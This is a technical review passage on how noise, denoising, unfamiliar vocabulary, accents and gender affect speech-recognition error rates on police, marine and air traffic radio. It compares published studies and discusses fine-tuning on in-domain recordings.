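
In the same experiment, one outdoor sound cut Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on spoken arithmetic problems from 91% to 63%, while its score on questions about spoken passages barely changed, from 81.0% to 80.8%. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that noise harms reasoning more than perception. Mishearing is a simpler explanation that fits the results at least as well, because a passage usually contains several clues to the answer, while one misheard number is enough to get an arithmetic problem wrong. One misheard number can also make a clearance or an address wrong, so a modest rise in WER may understate the damage to them.

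When noise drowns out speech, a dispatcher would much rather have a model indicate that it can't hear than describe sounds that don't exist. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) added white noise to recordings and asked two models questions about them. Both models maintained their performance down to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB and did much worse below it. At −20 dB, where the noise has a hundred times the power of the speech, Qwen2.5's explanations indicated on some tests that it could hear nothing, while Audio Flamingo 3 sometimes described nonexistent sounds.

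### Competing voices

At the same SNR, some sounds raise WER far more than others. In Zhang and colleagues' test with three added sounds, Qwen3-Omni had a WER of 4.77% with classroom sounds and 259.56% with outdoor sounds. Qwen2-Audio's WER varied less: 9.95% with classroom sounds, 14.48% with farm animals, 24.64% with bad weather and 35.97% with outdoor sounds.

Human voices are probably the worst kind of noise for a speech recogniser. A steady hum or hiss spreads its energy over time, so the loudest parts of the speech still stand out above it. A second voice has its energy at the same frequencies as the first, changes at the same pace, and also contains words. The recogniser may transcribe the wrong person, or join half of one sentence to half of another, because nothing in the audio marks which speaker the user wants. Someone in a crowded room can use direction to follow one voice, but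 over a radio channel every sound comes from the same loudspeaker.

The measurements mostly agree, though none isolates the effect of voices. Zhang and colleagues attribute the outdoor result to children playing, but the outdoor mixtures also included birdsong, streams and footsteps. They think the classroom noise was easier because typing and ticking leave short silences when the speech is clear.

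For *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus*, Richey, Barrios and colleagues (2018) played audiobook recordings through a loudspeaker in real rooms while other loudspeakers played distracting sounds, and recorded the result with microphones around each room.

| Condition | Average SNR | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 41.7 dB | 9.3% |
| Played in a room, no distraction | 23.6 dB | 19.0% |
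| With television | 22.2 dB | 27.6% |
| With music | 19.2 dB | 29.3% |
| With babble (nine people talking) | 18.4 dB | 33.0% |

Babble caused the highest WER, but it also had the lowest SNR and came from three loudspeakers, while the television and music came from one. The television result is more informative. Television soundtracks contain a lot of speech, and adding one raised WER by 8.6 points while lowering the average SNR by only 1.4 dB. Music lowered the SNR by another 3 dB but added only 1.7 points. The comparison is rough because the SNR figures cover two rooms and the error rates only one. The recogniser is also eight years old, and a modern one would make fewer errors in all these conditions.

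Distance raised the error rate about as much as any of the distractions did. Playing the speech across a quiet room doubled it, partly because echoes from the walls blur one sound into the next. The same problem affects emergency callers who put the phone on speaker to free their hands for chest compressions.

By contrast, in Chondhekar and colleagues' medical test, loud white noise raised Whisper's WER to 16.19%, while hospital background noise, which included distant conversations, raised it only to 8.82%. But they set the level of the white noise by amplitude and that of the hospital noise by SNR, so the white noise may have been stronger.

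### Cleaning the audio first

Removing noise from a recording before the recogniser processes it often increases the error rate of current systems.

Chondhekar and colleagues tested a denoiser called MetricGAN+. It divides the audio into a grid of cells, each covering a short slice of time and a narrow range of frequencies. A neural network sets how much of each cell to keep, and the software rebuilds the audio from what remains. The network was trained to score well on measures that predict how good and how intelligible speech will seem to human listeners, but its training did not reward correct transcripts.

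One study tested four recognisers on 500 original recordings and nine noisy versions of each, with and without denoising. Denoising increased WER in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. The median increase was 3.3 percentage points, and the mean was 7.8 because a few increases were very large. Denoising raised Whisper's WER from 8.82% to 25.83% on hospital noise at 10 dB, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 11.2% to 57.77% on the loudest white noise. Even on the original recordings, which had no added noise, it raised WER by between 1.3 and 3.2 points.

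The test used only one denoiser, with artificially added noise at 10 dB or higher, or white noise of fixed amplitude. Chondhekar and colleagues warn against concluding that all speech enhancement is harmful. But Zhang and colleagues also found that denoising increased transcription errors, using four other denoisers that ranged from simple signal processing to neural networks. With one classroom sound added, Qwen2-Audio had a WER of 4.24% without denoising and between 5.62% and 12.90% with it. With four sounds, its WER was 14.63% without denoising and at least 30.61% with it. However, a couple of the denoisers slightly improved Qwen2-Audio's answers to questions about spoken passages.

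*When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports that another method of cleaning audio made transcription worse. The paper used SAM-Audio, a model that separates one sound from a mixture, to clean Bengali and English recordings before Whisper transcribed them.

Chondhekar and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why denoised audio can sound cleaner but be harder to transcribe. The first is that denoising can't add information about what the speaker said, but it can remove some. An "s" is a kind of hiss, so a denoiser that reduces hiss may remove the "s" too. The second is that denoising leaves gaps and smears that rarely occur in natural recordings. Whisper was trained on a great deal of noisy speech and probably very little denoised speech, so the original noisy audio may be closer to its training data than the denoised version is. Their experiment can't show which explanation matters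 more.

Denoising can help when the recogniser is badly matched to the speech. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) tested it on speech from people with dysarthria, a condition that weakens control of the speech muscles. Denoising helped an off-the-shelf Whisper recognise single words. Fine-tuning Whisper on dysarthric speech helped far more, and denoising generally brought no further gain after that.

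Anyone installing a recogniser should therefore compare results with and without denoising on their own recordings, and check whether denoising is already on. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often suppress noise and echoes by default to help human listeners, so a clinic may be degrading its transcripts without having chosen to.

### Police radio in Chicago

Modern recognisers can transcribe audiobooks almost perfectly at 10 dB, but they do not transcribe police radio well. Srivastava and colleagues downloaded about 80,000 hours of Chicago police radio from a public website. Researchers and a professional service transcribed 46.2 hours of it, containing 62,080 transmissions averaging 2.7 seconds each.

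Transcribers put brackets around words they were 50 to 90% sure of and marked anything less certain as unintelligible. About 13% of the transmissions contain at least one such mark. The professional transcribers had a list of Chicago street names and police jargon.

The recordings came from 11 of the city's 13 dispatch zones. Srivastava and colleagues used 33 hours for training, 6.6 hours as a development set for choosing between models, and 6.6 hours for the final test. The table shows the final WER for five recognisers and the types of error each made on the development set, as a percentage of reference words.

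| Recogniser | Trained on police radio? | Substituted | Left out | Inserted | Final test WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | No | 25.1 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 50.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | No | 26.2 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 50.8% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT | No | 22.2 | 21.9 | 4.1 | 47.5% |
| Custom model on pre-trained speech features | Yes | 24.4 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 39.2% |
| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC, fine-tuned | Yes | 13.8 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 27.3% |

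All three off-the-shelf recognisers scored about 50%, but they failed in different ways. Parakeet, a relative of the transducer, left out more than a fifth of the words. Whisper left out fewer words but inserted many more that nobody had said. An invented phrase would be harder for a dispatcher to notice than a half-missing transmission, because it looks like any other text.

Whisper large-v3 had a clearly lower WER than large-v2 on the development set (51.4% against 57.4%), but the difference disappeared in the final test. The two sets had the same number of hours from the same source. With so many insertions, a few transcripts with long runs of inserted words might account for a change of this size. The result is a reason to be wary of small differences between recognisers on radio speech.

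Fine-tuning roughly halved the WER of the 616-million-parameter FastConformer on the development set, from 53.8% to 27.0%. A version with a fifth as many parameters reached 27.7%, so the extra size helped little. A 41-million-parameter model trained from scratch on only the 33 hours of police radio scored 51.9%, about the same as Whisper. The fine-tuned model also performed reasonably well in unfamiliar places. Its WER was 30 to 31% in two dispatch zones, with their own speakers and antennas, that Srivastava and colleagues had kept out of the training data.

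Before fine-tuning, many of the errors involved numbers. FastConformer often wrote "for" instead of "four" and "to" instead of "two". Whisper's most common mistake was "twenty" for "two", followed by "thirty" for "three". Some of these errors may come from the scoring method. If Whisper writes "26" when an officer says "two six", software has to turn the digits back into words and may produce "twenty six". But a few of the fine-tuned model's most frequent confusions, including "six" for "two", "two" for "three" and "eleven" for "seven", are plainly recognition errors and could send a car to the wrong address.

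Srivastava and colleagues then examined whether short or poor-quality transmissions explained the errors. Error rates were somewhat higher for shorter transmissions and for those with lower audio quality, but both relationships were weak, and fine-tuning made them weaker. They conclude that denoising is unlikely to help much. The laboratory tests support this conclusion, since noise alone raised error rates on audiobooks only slightly until it was nearly as strong as the speech. Unfamiliar vocabulary and very short messages with little context probably account for a large part of the 50%.

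The quality result relies on a neural network's estimate of each transmission's quality, because no clean version of the recordings exists. If the network judged radio audio poorly, and especially if it missed cut-off words or codec damage, the true relationship could be stronger than the measured one.

#### Did the machine match people?

Srivastava and colleagues scored transcribers against one another on the recordings that more than one person had transcribed. The median WER was 25.9% for the professionals and 28.9% for the others. Srivastava and colleagues describe the fine-tuned recogniser's 27.3% as roughly in the human range, but warn that the figures are not directly comparable.

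The people had more context than the recogniser, which processed each transmission alone. They worked through long recordings, often half an hour, and could use earlier transmissions to understand later ones. However, the clean-up missed some spelling differences, which made the people look less accurate than they were.

The two figures also measure different things. The recogniser's score measures how much its transcript differs from a reference, written by whichever annotator generally agreed best with the rest. The human score measures the difference between two people's transcripts, either of which may be wrong. If both people make mistakes independently and never make the same one, a disagreement of 26% means that each is wrong about 13% of the time. Transcribers do share some mistakes, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that people may be a good deal more accurate than the 26%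 implies.

The scoring also makes the models harder to compare because it treated the "unintelligible" mark as a word. Whisper and the off-the-shelf NVIDIA models could not output it, so each mark added at least one error to their totals, whatever they wrote. Srivastava and colleagues' custom models could output it, but often put it in the wrong place.

### Marine radio

Ships and coastal stations talk over very high frequency (VHF) radio, and a distress call may be the only warning that rescuers get. *Automatic Emergency Detection in Naval VHF Transmissions* (Gildevall and Johansson, 2021) describes how Sweden monitors these calls. A rescue centre in Gothenburg receives radio from 56 masts along the coast and the three largest lakes, and usually a single rescue leader listens to all of it. Messages can arrive at the same time, or while the leader is already handling an emergency, and much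 of the traffic on the distress channel isn't about emergencies.

Gildevall and Johansson adapted wav2vec 2.0 to this traffic and searched its transcripts for emergency keywords. Their model outperformed Google's transcription service and picked out most messages that contained a keyword. They proposed using it to back up a human listener. Its detection rate may be good enough for that, but would be far too low for a system that decided which calls the rescue leader hears.

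In the undated poster *marFM®, A Multilingual Automatic Speech Recognizer (ASR) for VHF-Radio Communication*, the German research centre Fraunhofer CML reports word error rates between 31.59% and 44.36% for four systems on six hours of real marine radio in English and German. The centre reports that its own recogniser, marFM, which it had trained on 56 hours of similar recordings, did best.

The other three were Whisper large-v2 and two versions of a wav2vec 2.0 model adapted to German. The German models were weak competition because the recordings were partly in English, and Fraunhofer CML was judging its own product. Even so, the lowest error rate was almost 32% after 56 hours of training on the right kind of audio, which shows how hard speech on this channel is to transcribe. Fraunhofer CML's product page, *marFM® and marFM® mobile*, describes the software as a supplement to VHF radio,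 not a replacement.

*SeaAlert* (Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) used artificial distress calls because real ones are scarce. A language model wrote 1,872 messages, a speech synthesiser read them in 109 voices, and the researchers added noise modelled on real marine recordings before running Whisper. The average WER was 29.6% at 12 dB and 36.2% at 6 dB. NVIDIA's recognisers had error rates below 3% on audiobooks at 5 dB, so the noise level alone can't explain these rates. Different recognisers account for part of the gap, and synthetic voices and the formatting of long numbers may account for more. But marine messages are also full of names and codes that a recogniser can't predict from context.

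In one example, a ship called MV Ocean Voyager, callsign ABC1234, sends a message beginning with "PAN PAN", the signal for an urgent situation short of immediate danger. At 12 dB, Whisper wrote "Motive Solution Voyager" and "ABC-34". At 6 dB, it recovered "Ocean Voyager" but wrote the callsign as "ABC-134" and the urgency signal as "PAM PAM". It transcribed the ship's position correctly both times. Rescuers would know where to go, but a program searching for the exact words "PAN PAN" could miss the 6 dB version.

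None of these results can replace measurements on fireground or military radio. Firefighters often speak through breathing masks, with pumps and alarms running nearby. Long-range military radio may bounce signals off the upper atmosphere, which makes the voice fade in and out within a sentence. A fire service or an army would need to test a recogniser on its own recordings and check which words the recogniser gets wrong as well as how many.

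## Unfamiliar words, phrasing and accents

Noise causes only some of the errors on working channels. Others occur because the speech differs from the training data in how it sounds, which words it contains and sometimes what a sound stands for. Each of these differences needs a different fix.

### Three kinds of shift

A recogniser learns from pairs of audio, X, and correct text, Y. There are two ways to write the probability of meeting a particular pair:

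$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Statisticians name the types of shift after the factor that changes between training and use.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the correct transcript for any given sound stays the same. When a controller in Prague says "descend" with a Czech accent, the correct transcript is still "descend", but a recogniser trained on American audiobooks was trained on few examples of that pronunciation. Static, clipping and very fast speech also cause covariate shift.

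**Label shift** is a change in how often each word occurs, P(Y), while the words sound the same as before. "To" is far more common than "two" in ordinary English, but controllers say "two" constantly. Because the words sound alike, a recogniser has to use frequency and context to tell them apart. *Automatic Speech Recognition Benchmark for Air-Traffic Communications* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Motlicek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "climb to two thousand" and "climb two two thousand". The first means a climb to 2,000 feet, but the second could be taken as a climb to 22,000 feet.

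If nothing but the frequencies has changed, software can correct for it:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

As an invented example, suppose a recogniser gives "to" a probability of 90% and "two" 10%, but "to" is a tenth as common on the radio as in the training text and "two" is three times as common. Multiplying each probability by the change in the word's frequency gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "to" and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for "two", so "two" becomes the more likely word, at about 77%. Developers can therefore correct for label shift using text alone, without new recordings. The correction fails for a word that never occurred in training, such as the name of a local navigation point, because the formula would divide by zero.

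**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), the correct output for a given sound. The sound "tree" means the word "tree" in an audiobook but the digit three when a pilot says it. A recogniser trained on audiobooks may process the pilot's audio perfectly and still produce the wrong text, and training it on more audiobooks would reinforce the mistake.

Real recordings combine unfamiliar words, phrasing and accents. Recordings from a new airport contain new voices, place names and phrasing, and usually come through different equipment.

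### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a trained model can do in a new setting. Its error there is at most the sum of three things: its error in the old setting, a measure of how different the inputs are, and the combined error of the best single model for both settings. In symbols:

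$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda$$

Here h is the trained model, and ε_S and ε_T are its error rates in the old setting (the source) and the new one (the target). D_S and D_T are the collections of source and target inputs, and H is the set of all models that training could have produced. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the distance d is twice the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one model in H can reach. Covariate shift raises d. Concept shift can raise λ, because a model given only the sound "tree" can't be right in both an audiobook and a cockpit.

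The bound rarely gives a usable number. Finding λ requires transcripts from the new setting, and a developer who has those can measure the error directly. Finding d exactly is also impossible for a large neural network, because it would require checking every pair of models the network can represent. Researchers usually estimate d by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier has error rate e, half of d is roughly 1 − 2e.

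A classifier can easily tell audiobooks from cockpit radio. If it is wrong 1% of the time and the model's source error is 2%, the bound is 0.02 + 0.98 + λ. That is at least 100%, so it places no useful limit on the error. The theorem also applies to yes-or-no decisions, not transcripts, whose WER can exceed 100%.

It is still a useful warning to anyone who buys a recogniser based on its benchmark scores, because a low error rate in the old setting reduces only one of the three terms.

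### Recordings of air traffic control

Air traffic control is a good case for measuring domain shift because research groups have collected transcribed recordings from many places. The collections are small, since transcription is slow and often needs active or retired controllers. According to Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues' 2020 paper, an hour of raw recording takes eight to ten hours of work and yields 10 to 15 minutes of speech after silences are removed.

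The 2022 study of wav2vec 2.0 by Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues used seven sets. The last column gives the WER of the team's older recogniser on the four sets where they report it.

| Set | What it contains | Hours for training / testing | SNR | Older recogniser, WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATS | London approach control | 18 / 0.9 | 20 dB or more | 7.7% |
| ISAVIA | Icelandic en-route control | 14 / 1 | 15–20 dB | 12.5% |
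| ATCO2-Test | Seven airports in Australia, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Switzerland | none / 1.1 | 10–15 dB | 24.7% |
| LiveATC-Test | Public radio from the US and four European countries | none / 1.8 | 5–15 dB | 35.8% |
| LDC-ATCC | Three US airports | 23 / 2.6 | 10–15 dB | – |
| UWB-ATCC | Controllers and pilots in Czech airspace | 10.4 / 2.6 | 20 dB or more | – |
| ATCOSIM | Ten non-native English speakers in control simulations | 8 / 2.4 | 20 dB or more | – |

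ATCOSIM is free and popular, but it is the least like a working frequency because its speakers used headset microphones in a simulator. The full ATCO2 collection is much larger, at 5,281 hours, but software generated nearly all of its transcripts. *ATCCaps*, which builds on ATCO2, treats those transcripts as noisy and uses the human-transcribed test set for its final evaluation.

### Separating noise from unfamiliarity

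The older recogniser's error rate rises from 7.7% in London to 35.8% on LiveATC as the signal-to-noise ratio falls. However, its 132 hours of training data included recordings from London and Iceland but nothing matching the other two test sets, so the two cleanest test sets were also the most familiar. The four error rates are therefore not enough to tell whether low noise or familiarity mattered more.

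For the benchmark's other results, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 twice, first on 32 hours of speech from London and Iceland only, and then on the more varied 132 hours. All figures below are for wav2vec 2.0 combined with a separate language model.

| Test set | Fine-tuned on 32 hours | Fine-tuned on 132 hours |
|---|---|---|
| London | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| Iceland | 7.3% | 9.1% |
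| ATCO2-Test | 31.2% | 21.2% |
| LiveATC-Test | 34.5% | 27.2% |

The ATCO2 recordings were equally noisy in both tests, yet the error rate fell by a third in the second. At least that much of the original error could therefore be removed without cleaner audio. Some of the gain may have come from training on noisy audio, since the extra 100 hours included noisy American recordings, and the second model also trained for twice as many steps. Error rates for London and Iceland rose slightly, so a developer serving one airport would choose a different training set than a developer serving twenty.

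### From one airport to another

Training on one collection and testing on another is a cleaner test of unfamiliarity. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues did this with 11 hours from each of LDC-ATCC and UWB-ATCC, using the same model and training settings. They also kept speakers in each collection's training part out of its test part.

| Trained on | Tested on LDC-ATCC (US) | Tested on UWB-ATCC (Czech) | Tested on ATCO2-Test |
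|---|---|---|---|
| LDC-ATCC | 25.0% | 64.1% | 58.7% |
| UWB-ATCC | 54.6% | 21.9% | 47.9% |

Each model made more than twice as many errors on the other model's recordings as on its own. Noise does not explain this gap well, because the model trained on noisy American radio had an error rate of 64.1% on the cleaner Czech recordings and 25.0% on its own noisy test set. Both models ran without a separate language model, so their error rates are higher than those in the London and Iceland tests.

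The 2020 benchmark by Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues shows the same pattern with a different kind of recogniser. One version was trained on 39 hours of mostly German- and Czech-accented speech, and another on 138 hours of mostly American, French and southern European speech. On recordings from Vienna, the first version had a WER of 7.5% and the second 30.2%, so the extra training data did not make up for its poor match to those recordings. On French-accented recordings from Airbus, the first had a WER of 66.7% and the second 14.5%. Training on both sets together gave the lowest WER on both test sets, 6.6% for Vienna and 14.4% for Airbus.

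The researchers attribute the large differences to whether the training data included the test speakers' accents. That is plausible, but accent, local vocabulary and recording equipment all changed at once. The training set that gave good results in Vienna also contained other recordings from Vienna, and the one that gave good results on the Airbus test contained other Airbus recordings.

Another of their tests better separates the effect of sound from that of vocabulary. They trained the acoustic part of a recogniser, which links sounds to speech units, on about 1,500 hours of audiobooks and sentences read by volunteers, then added a dictionary and language model built from air traffic transcripts. These supplied the right words and their frequencies, but the recogniser still had a WER of 43.3% in Prague, 63.4% on ATCOSIM, 77.5% on the Airbus recordings and 95.8% in Vienna. ATCOSIM has little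 noise, so accent and speaking speed are the likelier causes there. The Vienna error rate is so high that the recordings may have been incompatible with the training audio in some way.

Unfamiliar words also cause recognisers to leave words out. In the Prague test, 3.3% of the spoken words were missing from the recogniser's dictionary, compared with 1.1% in Vienna and almost none in the other two sets. A recogniser that works with whole words cannot output a word that isn't in its dictionary, and this one often omitted such words. A system that assembles words from smaller pieces reduced the WER in Prague from 7.9% to 5.1%, entirely because of fewer deletions, but increased it from 6.6% to 7.6% in Vienna and from 5.2% to 7.2% on ATCOSIM.

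Whisper and other recent recognisers build words from smaller pieces, so they can in principle write any place name, but they may still replace an unfamiliar one with a common English phrase.

### Off-the-shelf recognisers on air traffic speech

Published tests on aviation speech so far provide little evidence that general-purpose recognisers can do without local fine-tuning, though some of the highest error rates probably overstate the problem.

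Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University tried off-the-shelf speech recognition tools on recordings from 12 busy US airports and found an 80% word error rate, according to AIN's *Embry-Riddle Develops AI System To Enhance Aviation Radio Communications*. Customising the recogniser brought the rate below 15%. The article does not name the tools or explain the scoring. Most of the speakers were presumably American, so foreign accents are unlikely to be the main reason for the high rate.

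Wee and colleagues, who work for Singapore's air force, tested three versions of Whisper on radio speech with Southeast Asian accents. The best had a WER of 93.40%. All three also did badly on ATCOSIM, with WERs between 80.35% and 91.06%, even though its audio is clean and its speakers have European accents.

An 80% error rate is suspiciously high for clean recordings of a limited vocabulary. Number formatting may account for much of it, as it did in the earlier Lufthansa example, but Wee and colleagues do not report whether they converted numbers to a common form before scoring.

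There is other evidence that scoring matters. *ASTRA* (Chew, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same organisation about a training simulator for controllers, reports an error rate of 80.49% for Whisper's large model on ATCOSIM. Its literature review, however, cites 16.74% for plain Whisper on the same collection, from an earlier project called WhisperATC. The same sentence gives 16.74% for a second result, so one of the two may be a copying error. If 16.74% is the right figure for ATCOSIM, a change of model version probably doesn't explain nearly five times as many errors, and different scoring rules are the most likely cause.

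Fine-tuning also teaches a model to write numbers the way the transcripts do, which lowers WER even if the model recognises speech no better. The improvement over plain Whisper that Wee and colleagues report may therefore come partly from formatting. Their smallest fine-tuned model had a WER of 9.82% on the Southeast Asian recordings but 51.11% on ATCOSIM and 57.35% on ATCO2. That gap is too large for formatting alone to explain, and it fits the results from the Czech and American collections.

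A newer commercial model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, did somewhat better on a different kind of aviation speech. In *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*, Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues (2025) used it to transcribe 250 radio calls from a small airport near Pittsburgh with no control tower. The model's WER was 60.55% without any information about the airport and 33.97% when the prompt included local terms and a list of nearby aircraft.

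Pilots at such airports announce their plans to one another in a looser style than controllers use. The same aircraft may be called "N123AB", "Cessna 23AB" or just "Skyhawk", depending on who is talking. Sangeetha and colleagues found that recognisers built for air traffic control also performed poorly on these calls, because they had been trained on speech from controllers and airliners. Buyers therefore can't assume that a recogniser built for "air traffic speech" will work on all aviation radio calls.

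#### Cockpit conversation

Nareddy and colleagues' German–English cockpit recordings help separate the effects of vocabulary and setting, because the speakers were all middle-aged male pilots and the team normalised the text before scoring. Whisper's large model did best on interviews, even though the pilots used aviation terms in them.

| Type of speech | Recordings | WER with the best normaliser |
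|---|---|---|
| Interviews with pilots | 12 | 23.75% |
| Structured decision-making (a procedure called FORDEC) | 3 | 43.09% |
| Take-off briefings and checklists | 10 | 44.89% |
| Responses to aircraft system warnings | 11 | 49.48% |
| Landing briefings and checklists | 5 | 64.86% |

Technical words alone therefore can't explain the errors in the cockpit. In an interview, a pilot explains things in full sentences to someone outside the job. Checklists consist of clipped calls and replies that make sense only to the crew, with German and English mixed and people talking over one another. Cockpit noise may also contribute. With only three to twelve recordings of each type, the ranking of the four cockpit tasks could easily change, but all four had far higher error rates than the interviews.

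The recognisers named in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. However, *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?* (2026) describes general-purpose models like Whisper as unsuitable for this work. It reports good results from training on recordings from many different places, even with machine-generated transcripts.

### Accents and dialects

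Air traffic recordings rarely isolate the effect of accent on error rates, because speakers with different accents usually work at different airports. Chew and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison by testing the same recognisers on ATCOSIM, general Singaporean English, and aviation speech from Singapore.

| Recogniser | European accents, aviation (ATCOSIM) | Singaporean accents, general speech | Singaporean accents, aviation |
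|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 80.49% | 24.44% | 78.81% |
| Whisper small | 91.05% | 27.05% | 107.80% |
| Parakeet | 53.22% | 21.90% | 63.12% |
| MERaLiON 2 | 48.63% | 19.48% | 73.95% |

Among Singaporean speakers, the error rate of Whisper's large model was three times as high on aviation speech as on general speech. Within aviation, its error rate was almost the same for European and Singaporean accents. The clearest evidence that training on the accent was not enough comes from MERaLiON 2, whose developers trained it on Singaporean speech. It made the fewest errors on general conversation in that accent but still had a WER of almost 74% when the subject was aviation.

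If the team left numbers in different formats, the comparison overstates the WER for both aviation sets and therefore how much aviation speech increases errors. The Singaporean aviation recordings are internal, so outsiders cannot check their noise level. The paper also contains at least one inconsistency, giving the WER of the team's own system on those recordings as 23.45% in the text and 14.45% in a table.

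Accent does affect accuracy, though. All but one of the models in the table did worse on Singaporean aviation speech than on ATCOSIM, with a gap of 25 points for MERaLiON 2. Wee and colleagues also cite a survey of air traffic speech in which accuracy varied by up to 26.37% between accents.

Pre-training on many languages may help a little, but only when the fine-tuning data is also varied. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues compared English-only wav2vec 2.0 with XLS-R, a version pre-trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. After fine-tuning on the varied 132 hours, the multilingual model had a lower WER on the two heavily accented sets, 19.8% against 21.2% on ATCO2 and 24.9% against 27.2% on LiveATC. But after fine-tuning on only the London and Iceland data, it was worse than the English-only model on all four test sets.

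Outside aviation, researchers have measured accent and dialect gaps more directly. The best-known study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average WER was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers, and all five systems showed a gap.

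The recognisers could have made more errors on Black speakers because they handled the pronunciation badly, which is a form of covariate shift, or because the wording and grammar differed. To separate these causes, Koenecke and colleagues compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. The error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, which suggests that the cause was pronunciation and rhythm. More text would do little to fix that. The recognisers they tested are long out of date, so the error rates don't describe current systems, but the method is still good.

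Later studies found that the gaps persisted. DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested commercial services on recordings of people from 171 countries reading the same paragraph aloud, and found that accuracy differed by the speaker's country of birth. Graham and Roll (2024), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, found that Whisper was more accurate for native than for non-native accents, and for American than for British or Australian English. Both studies used ordinary speech, so they don't measure how large the gaps would be over radio.

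An average WER can hide such a gap. If nine controllers in a control centre have an error rate of 4% and the tenth has 14%, the average is 5%. That may look acceptable in a procurement document, but the tenth controller will have to correct the software more than three times as often as the others.

### Gender

The little evidence on air traffic speech suggests that error rates are lower for women than for men. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on 3.5 hours of men's speech from ATCOSIM and measured a WER of 28.72% on other recordings of men. The same experiment with women's speech gave 12.37%. Speaking rate doesn't explain the difference, because the women spoke faster, at 3.4 words per second against 2.9. The researchers suspect a bias from pre-training but call for more thorough experiments.

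Their caution is justified because ATCOSIM has only ten speakers, so one or two men with unusual voices or strong accents could produce much of the gap. The gap was also smaller when the model had trained on other collections. After training on the American recordings, the error rate was 41.1% for men and 35.7% for women, and after training on the Czech ones it was 32.5% for men and 24.6% for women. If the pre-trained model simply handled men's voices badly, the gap would probably vary less.

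Koenecke and colleagues also found higher error rates for men than for women, and the gap was much wider among Black speakers (41% for men, 30% for women) than among white speakers (21% and 17%). Reporting error rates by race or gender alone would have hidden how badly the recognisers did for Black men. Aviation studies often can't compare even men and women. Nareddy and colleagues recorded no women, so their results don't show how the software would perform for female pilots.

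## Adapting a recogniser with in-domain data and context

Developers deal with domain shift mainly by training the recogniser further on recordings from the place where it will work and by giving it outside information, such as which aircraft are on the frequency. Further training removes far more word errors than outside information, which mostly helps with callsigns.

### How fine-tuning works

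Fine-tuning continues a recogniser's training on a small set of transcribed in-domain recordings. For each recording, the model assigns a probability to every token of the correct transcript, and the software adds these up into a single number called the loss. For an encoder-decoder such as Whisper, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X)$$

where X is the audio, the y's are the correct tokens, and θ stands for all the model's parameters. Suppose a pilot says "niner" and the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2. That token adds 1.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it would add only 0.1. The software works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all by a small step, and goes on to the next batch of recordings.

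The 2022 wav2vec 2.0 benchmark followed this procedure with the CTC loss. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues added a 32-character output layer to the pre-trained network and froze the layers that process the raw waveform. They then trained the rest for 10,000 steps, using 72 recordings in each. With a training set of 100 recordings, the network would process each one about 7,200 times. The software masked random stretches of the input so that no two passes were quite the same.

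### How much data it takes

Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues repeated the training with different amounts of speech from London and Iceland, each time testing on other recordings from the same source. They obtained these results without a separate language model.

| Transcribed speech used for training | London, WER | Iceland, WER |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 minutes | 43.9% | 40.6% |
| About 50 minutes | 22.7% | 21.3% |
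| About 4 hours | roughly 10% | roughly 10% |
| About 14 hours | 6.8% | 8.8% |

Using ten times as much speech halved the error rate, and a further increase of about five times halved it again. Adding more speech after that made less difference. The last row is less certain than the others because its figures are identical to those the paper gives for a model trained on both sets together, a total of 32 hours.

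With about eight hours of speech, the fine-tuned model outperformed the team's older recogniser, which had trained on four times as much. On live recordings from the public American and Czech sets, the model needed 50 minutes of speech to reach about 40%, compared with five minutes on those from London and Iceland. Noise can't be the only reason for the difference, because the Czech recordings have little of it.

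Transcribing four hours of speech would take between 130 and 240 hours at the rate the same team gave in 2020. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues estimate that annotators can halve the work by correcting a draft from an in-domain recogniser instead of transcribing from scratch. However, an annotator who reads a plausible wrong digit before hearing the audio may leave it in, and the reference transcript then contains the recogniser's mistake.

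They also say that a recogniser needs a WER below 5% to help controllers more than it delays them. None of the models in the table has a WER that low.

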